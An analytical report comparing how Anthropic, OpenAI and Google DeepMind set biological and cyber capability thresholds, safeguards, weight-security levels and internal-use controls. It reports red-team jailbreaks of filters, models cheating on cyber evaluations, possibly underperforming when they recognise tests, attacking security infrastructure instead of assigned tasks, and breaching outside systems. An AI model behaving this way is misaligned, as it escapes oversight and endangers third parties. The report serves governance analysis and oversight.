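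These differences don't support strong conclusions, because the trials were small and Anthropic reported the results without confidence intervals. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so Opus 4.6 may have underperformed. Laboratory automation and specialised design tools are making the later stages easier, so the difficulty of those stages offers no permanent reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed the threshold, so a developer's decision depends heavily on how it treats uncertainty.

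### What users met

The table shows the main safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put in place against biological misuse when they released the two models. Both companies also had controls to prevent theft of the models.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Refuses dangerous requests | Refuses help with weapons; gives only general answers on research that others could misuse |
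| **Live filters** | Classifiers check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content | A quick classifier picks out biology; a second model then judges whether the answer is safe to show |
| **Finding misuse** | Slower checks after the conversation; rewards for reporting jailbreaks; monitoring of forums and black markets | Automated and human review; bans; reports to the police in extreme cases; rewards for reporting flaws |
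| **Vetted users** | Exemptions from some filters for organisations that Anthropic has checked | A special access programme in preparation, with help on weapons still off limits |

These safeguards didn't exactly match the thresholds that prompted them. Anthropic's threshold then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its live classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's threshold was about novices, but the company designed its safeguards to cover experts too, because specialists had warned that experts could use the model to make known threats. Someone comparing only the two thresholds would have overestimated the reach of Anthropic's filters and underestimated that of OpenAI's safeguards.

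Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions. It reasoned that making a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so an attacker would gain little from a single answer. It therefore didn't aim to block individual facts that are easy to find elsewhere. OpenAI likewise allowed general scientific explanations that wouldn't help anyone do laboratory work.

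Both sets of safeguards had known weaknesses. Outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, and the company says it identified effective fixes for them. When biologists with doctorates tried to get dangerous answers from GPT-5, its training alone produced a safe response 92% of the time, up from 83% for o3. OpenAI relied on the filters to catch the rest. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second filter caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about a third of the content it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous conversations.

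SecureBio's results for GPT-5 were more encouraging. With the safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form and agentic tests. It rarely if ever refused the short knowledge questions, so a user could still get expert-level answers. This is good evidence that GPT-5's safeguards blocked the kind of extended help that worried both companies, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro would have done better or worse.

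Because of this finding, Google's framework did not require Gemini 3 Pro to have the safeguards that come with a critical level. Google could still train the model to refuse and filter its answers. At the end of 2025, all three models might therefore have refused the same dangerous request, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had placed their models in a category that called for special protection. Google had more freedom to change its safeguards later without breaking a commitment.

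Scientists with legitimate questions could also get different levels of help. Anthropic already offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, while OpenAI was still building its programme. A vaccine researcher whose work triggered the filters might have got more help from Claude if their employer qualified.

### The newer models and the upper thresholds

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reversed its precautionary decision by the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic kept the same classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI again treated its new GPT-5.5 as High. Attention has since moved towards the upper thresholds, which concern new kinds of weapons.

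OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on both levels. Astra scored 48% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, well above the 36% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. It also scored about 58% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen, compared with about 41% for GPT-5 a year earlier. But it fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical threshold. These tests, three of which are new, involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments.

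OpenAI describes the pass marks on these tests as preliminary. It drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set the marks for the three new tests, and says that doing so was difficult. It retired an earlier test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one correct answer.

Anthropic has had trouble with the wording of its thresholds. In the system card for Opus 4.7, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes the lower one. The wording of the upper threshold, for novel weapons, was a bigger problem. It then covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as expert teams with moderate resources, and Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this applied to many existing models. It still decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match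 the danger it had in mind.

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets it only if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could use it for the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that only saved such a team months of reading would give it significant help but wouldn't meet the new definition.

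The revision also lowered the amount of harm required. The old version referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's. This change makes the threshold easier to reach, although the revision made it harder to reach in another respect. The revision probably made little difference to how Anthropic treated Opus 4.7. But in April a critic could have quoted the policy's wording to argue that the model had reached the threshold, and that argument has been much harder to make since May.

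The three companies differ much more on what should happen at this level. If a model became Critical in biology, OpenAI's framework would require the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had only one critical level for these weapons, and the level the company added in April 2026 was lower.

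## Cyberattack capability: GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that could take over a small, poorly defended company network without human help. OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattack capability and released GPT-5.5 to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic had no such threshold, but it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected.

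### The rules in April 2026

OpenAI rates a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks today, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before its own staff use the model on a large scale.

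OpenAI's Critical threshold is largely about zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe, and its rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

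Google DeepMind had one critical level for cyberattacks. Under its September 2025 wording, a model reaches this level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with what attackers could do without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think this describes roughly the same danger as OpenAI's High threshold, although Google's wording is about consequences and OpenAI's is about abilities. Google had no level corresponding to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

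In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that a model able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. It dropped cyberattacks as a category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without deciding either. Anthropic kept testing its models for these abilities, but no test result would require it to add safeguards.

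### Ten attempts at the same network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried both models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the test doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

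Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models' performance was still improving as they approached this limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might succeed more often. A failure within the limit doesn't show that a model can't complete the attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Published counts of how often they did so differ. The table gives the figures from AISI's first evaluation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and Anterola and colleagues.

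| Source | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | – | 1 of 10 |
| AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The rise from three to six came from a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. A developer that tests a model only once could miss an improvement of this size. The figure of two for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because Anterola and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI's system card, which reports one.

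With only ten attempts per model, the gap between six successes and two could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. If the eight successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, one model or the other would get at least six of them about 17% of the time. With AISI's own figures from May, six and three, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

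Other tests don't clearly separate the models either. Both averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its shorter cyber tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview may have been better at turning flaws into working attacks, since one outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite put it about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

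Completing The Last Ones isn't enough to meet OpenAI's High threshold, because its network has no defenders and is hardly a "reasonably hardened" target. Mythos Preview better fits the other half of the definition, which covers finding and exploiting flaws, because it had discovered a real software flaw on its own. Anterola and colleagues conclude that it was High by OpenAI's definition.

### Filters for everyone or access for a few

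OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical. In the company's tests, the model could spend days searching widely used software for flaws and found some promising ones, but it never produced a complete working attack on a real target by itself.

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to the public with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a two-stage filter like the one it used for biology. For ordinary users, this filter also blocked some defensive work, such as large-scale searches for flaws. OpenAI could restrict or ban accounts that showed signs of malicious intent.

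Security professionals could get more help through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies its users' identities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to build a working demonstration of the flaw. It builds one for vetted users so they can check whether a repair works, but it won't try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, will also attack the live system. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more willing to help with such tasks rather than more capable of them, and first offered it to defenders of critical infrastructure.

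Before launch, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's filters and got the model to comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Other outside experts tested the final version separately, and it blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found and verified.

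Anthropic chose a simpler restriction. It limited Mythos Preview to a small group of defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). The partners included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, as McCann reported in *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Glasswing as a $100 million-plus effort to secure critical software.

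A criminal with no special connections could open an OpenAI account and look for a way past GPT-5.5's filters, but to use Mythos Preview they would first have had to get into a partner's systems or steal the model.

Anthropic's restriction also shut out legitimate users. A hospital security team outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview to look for its own weaknesses, but it could apply to OpenAI's programme. OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally who is allowed to defend themselves. If these models help defenders more than attackers, withholding one from the public could leave people less safe. It's hard to say which group they help more, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the benefits to defenders.

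### Whether the threshold explains the difference

Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently because only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold. They present GPT-5.5 as an example of a threshold that worked. OpenAI had set a condition in advance, the test results clearly met it, and safeguards followed. At Anthropic, the results for Mythos Preview did not trigger any part of the company's policy.

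They are right about Anthropic's policy, but their account of OpenAI doesn't fit the order of events. OpenAI had already treated two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, as High, although neither had completed The Last Ones. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that the company had been preparing for models at this level since at least December 2025. OpenAI carried the classification over to GPT-5.5 and, because of that model's results, strengthened safeguards that were already running.

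The bigger problem is that Anthropic, the company without a threshold, limited access more tightly. A High rating requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards but does not limit how many people may use the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* gives the same rating to another model in the family. Under OpenAI's rule, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone with a good enough filter.

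Anterola and colleagues also estimate the expected harm from different kinds of release. They judge that public access to the most advanced models was too risky in June 2026, even with strong safeguards, but that vetted access might have been acceptable. If their estimate is right, Anthropic's response protected the public better than OpenAI's.

A more likely explanation is that Anthropic considered its model unusually dangerous, while OpenAI was confident in its filters. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. They argued, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic needed to be so strict. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards from the start, so its launch isn't evidence that either model would have been safe without them.

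### What a written rule adds

OpenAI's threshold did make the company easier to predict than a decision made for one model would have. In 2025, a bank planning its defences could read which abilities would lead OpenAI to add safeguards, and then learn in December that the company was preparing for models with those abilities. Nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's policy that its next major model would go only to selected partners.

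A published threshold also helps outsiders hold a company to account. OpenAI had to explain why GPT-5.5 was High and not Critical, and a reader who disagrees can compare the evidence with the published definition. Anyone who thought the restriction on Mythos Preview was too strict or too lax had no standard in Anthropic's policy to measure it against.

The rule matters most if the company later changes its mind. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone a week later with no cyber safeguards, it wouldn't have violated any cyber threshold, because Anthropic had none. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with GPT-5.5 without breaking or rewriting its framework.

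Companies do rewrite their frameworks, however. Anthropic removed its unfinished cyber category about two months before it announced a model that would have made the category important. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, when, according to Axios, its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* calls commercial pressure the real test of whether the framework will hold. Anyone who compares the two versions of a framework can at least see what changed, and the company can expect questions about it.

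### General access to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the public for only about two months, until it released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement. The company also released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

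With Fable 5, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach of releasing a model to the public and intercepting dangerous requests. It may have had good reasons, since the Glasswing partners had had time to repair some of their software and Anthropic had had time to build safeguards. But its policy had no cyber threshold specifying what had to be in place before such a model's public release, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company had met its own conditions.

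The commentary *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) claims that the US government had Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June and was involved when the model returned in July. If this one blogger's account is accurate, the government influenced access to these models that summer more than Anthropic's framework did.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber abilities. These could show more clearly what its models can do, but Anthropic would still have to decide which results require which safeguards.

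### A Critical model reaches the public

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some of its work on Astra in August, rated the model Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra within days.

The evidence was strong but didn't fully match the threshold's definition. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware and found a large improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither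 model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI could have used results like these to argue that Astra was still only High, but it chose the more cautious rating.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating. It planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a model that refused more cyber requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and added monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

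This is closer to how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview than GPT-5.5's release was, at least for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI described them publicly on 1 September, in the same post where it concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The rule forced OpenAI to slow down and explain itself, but OpenAI also wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

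There was soon some reason to question part of that judgement. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both results can be right, but OpenAI's evidence didn't cover every situation in which the model might misbehave.

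### The institute's harder test

Meanwhile, AISI and the security company SpecterOps had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. It had stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a goal and had to work out how to reach it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

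On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These samples are about as small as those in April, but the results are much clearer. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with the same 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74%.

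The newer model was also faster and cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many targets if they could keep the model from refusing.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show whether a member of the public could get either model to do this. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and no security team that might have noticed the attack. Some standard Windows protections were also off. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve the models' results.

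Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical. Zero Energy is stronger evidence for this rating than The Last Ones was for the High rating in April, because the network was hardened, the models were given only a goal, and Help Net Security reports that they devised new techniques to reach it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though it thought the newest models could probably compromise some British organisations by themselves.

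Google's rule could lead to a different conclusion from the same results. If Gemini 4, Google's autumn 2026 generation of models, also succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, it might reach Google's alert threshold. Google would still have to decide that the model added severe harm in practice before placing it at the critical level. AISI's test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker or whether defenders would catch them, so Google couldn't decide this from the test alone. Google could reasonably object that breaking into a simulated network with no security team is a poor measure of harm, but it would then need to explain what evidence would be enough.

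## Protecting model weights from theft

Filters, account bans and identity checks work only when people use a model through its developer. A thief who has the weights can avoid all of them, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. The copy keeps any training to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can probably undo that with a little more training.

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND (2024) estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or at most $500 for 100 million tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

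### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their skill and resources and defines a security level for each. A company at a given level should also have the protections of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, access logs |
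| **SL2** | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, approval by more than one person |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights mostly on a network with no outside connection |

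The hardware limits at SL4 slow theft because model files are large. If a company's equipment lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the room that holds a one-terabyte model, stealing the whole model takes 100 days, and the company has more time to notice. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, and SL5 calls for eight.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. For example, strong encryption does little to protect the weights if an engineer with the keys takes a bribe.

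The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less certain than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, although a 2026 proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has begun to set out requirements for it.

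### A level, an attacker or neither

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" at its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The additions may include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and exercises that simulate advanced hackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher standard than the company had before April 2026.

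Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. It sets these levels higher because a thief could use such a model to develop other dangerous abilities.

Google's reasons for stopping at 2+ elsewhere are more debatable. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model. But a more capable group could steal it and sell or publish it. For cyberattacks, Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences to limit the damage, and thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile.

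Naming a level also leaves Google some discretion. The company follows RAND's security goals rather than its lists of measures, and it may depart from a recommended level if, for example, it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic defines its ASL-3 Security Standard by the types of attackers it covers. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some of its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The promise excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The company expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or related work.

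That standard applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If the company could neither meet the standard nor find an equally good temporary substitute, it would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. The current policy has no such rule.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, lists encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening, limits on how fast anyone can query the weights, and independent audits. These are sensible measures, and several also appear in RAND's lists. But the document doesn't name a security level or an outside attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI expects the measures to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Under OpenAI's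 Preparedness Framework, a High rating in any of the three areas triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer and document | Which models | Protection of weights | What the company specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, version 3.1** | Critical for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | 2+ | A level |
| | Substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | A level |
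| | Can fully automate AI research | SL4, for the whole field | A level |
| **Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025)** | Can help novices make weapons or automate entry-level research | ASL-3 | Attackers |
| **Anthropic, version 3.4** | Can help novices make known weapons | At least existing ASL-3 protections | Measures, with ASL-3 as the minimum |
| | Can replace experts on new weapons, or automate research | Roughly SL4, recommended for the industry | A level, but not for itself |
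| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework** | All models the document covers | A list of controls | Neither |

ASL-3 and Google's 2+ are probably closer than their names suggest. Both go beyond SL2 to cover well-organised criminals, and neither has to stop a state determined to steal a particular model. They differ most clearly in how they treat insiders.

### Which employees count as a threat

In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against. It had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defined the word by access rather than skill, so the exception covers any employee who has standing access to systems that process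 model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore did not require protection against the engineers best placed to steal the model, though it still covered theft by other employees, such as sales staff.

The changelog in Anthropic's policy gives two reasons. First, the biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so theft by employees added little to the risk. Second, the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

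The first argument has a serious weakness because it is based on the number of employees who might steal the model, while the harm depends on how many people can use the copy. If one engineer posted the weights online, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic was worried about.

The exclusion also affects defense against outside attackers because, as RAND points out, protections against insiders make it harder for hackers to pose as employees or take over their devices. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND includes them at SL3.

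The timing is also open to criticism. When a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, the requirement looks negotiable, even if the change is justified. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not say in its changelog whether it could have met the old standard.

The actual protection may not have changed. In October 2024, Anthropic had already planned to remove standing high-level access to the weights, require a colleague's approval for temporary access, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. These measures would make theft harder for the engineers whom the standard later excluded. But after May 2025, Anthropic could have weakened its protection against those engineers and still met ASL-3.

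Google did the opposite a year later, when it added insiders to the threats it guards against at a similar biological threshold. If Anthropic is right that insiders barely affect this risk, part of Google's upgrade was unnecessary. Google's approach seems more sensible, because a single leak is enough to expose the weights and nobody can reverse it.

### SL4 for the industry

Anthropic's second change concerned much more capable models. Under version 2.2, a model able to dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect it against theft by states.

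Since February 2026, state-level security has been a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to SL4 at its thresholds for new chemical or biological weapons and for automated research. It doesn't commit to that level in its own plans, though by April 2026 it had started the first of its ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic's main reason for declining to commit to SL4 is that one company can't make the industry safe by itself, and slowing down alone could leave the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement on SL5, but this is weak support because RAND made no such judgement about SL4.

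RAND expects SL4 to be expensive. It may require companies to change how they set up their data centres, and it demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. A company that made these sacrifices alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. Cost and competition are real obstacles, but an agreement or a law could remove them.

Anthropic would also let the required security level depend on who has joined such an agreement. It recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime, and says members needn't treat one another as threats. If all the states with the best hackers joined, for example, the strongest remaining attackers might be criminals, and security below SL4 could be enough.

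Google also says the whole field must adopt SL4 for automated research. The two companies roughly agree on how well developers should protect their most dangerous models, but neither has unconditionally promised to do so alone.

### What outsiders can check

AI companies have a poor record of showing that they keep their promises on security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the US government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero. The scores were based on public disclosures, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security and didn't disclose it.

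Weaker evidence comes from *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". If the estimate is roughly right, SL4 would be a big step for most of them.

The security of model weights is harder for outsiders to check than a filter is. Anyone with an account can send a filter dangerous requests and see what gets through, but outsiders can't lawfully try to steal the weights without the company's permission. Companies also have good reason to keep the details secret, since a full description of their defences would help thieves. Even the company may not know that its defences have failed, since most advanced intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND.

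Independent audits help, but they cover only what the company asks auditors to check. OpenAI's auditors check it against general information security standards, which aren't tied to any of the attackers RAND describes. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether those procedures have produced good results.

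RAND later studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards. It identified capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement as essential. The published frameworks supply some of the requirements but leave most of the verification and nearly all of the enforcement to the companies.

### The easiest model to steal

When several developers have similar models, a thief needs to rob only one of them. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies, have equally dangerous models. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone steals Alder's and a 20% chance that someone steals Birch's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is

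1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8%

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have a 1% and a 20% chance of having their model weights stolen. If Alder spent heavily and made theft impossible, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would fall only from about 21% to 20%. If Birch matched Alder's existing security instead, it would fall to about 2%. The difference could be even greater, because thieves who can't get into Alder may turn to Birch.

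Google makes the same point when it says its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. The argument is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead. If only Alder's model can automate AI research, stealing Birch's model won't give anyone that ability, and Alder's security protects the public while its lead lasts. Once Birch catches up, the public depends much more on Birch's security.

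## Safeguards during training and internal use

Some of the most capable models never reach the public. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff were using one called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Safeguards that begin at public release would never apply to Model 2, and protecting its weights from theft wouldn't prevent harm caused by the model itself or by employees using it.

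### What can go wrong before release

Developers train models by letting them attempt huge numbers of tasks, often with tools and the ability to run programs, before anyone knows how the models will behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 because it had underestimated what the model could do. Once employees start using a model, it may get access to source code and internal networks that customers never see. If it helps build or test the next model, its mistakes or sabotage could affect that model too.

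Tests before internal use can miss these problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of employees used it, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session.

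This is a good reason to have safeguards in place before internal use starts, but a weaker reason to ban internal use until a model has passed every test. The tests failed to detect the problem, and a small, closely watched group of employees found it before any customer could.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different duties before they release a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind require certain safeguards before some internal uses, and OpenAI also requires security controls while it develops a model with High capability. Anthropic's main duty is to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

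The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, thirty days is long enough that a model's successor might be nearly ready by the time the public could read about the model.

### Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

All three companies have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic set its threshold because such a model could make every other danger arrive much sooner.

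| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
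| **Google, acceleration** | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 security; safeguards before release and before risky internal use |
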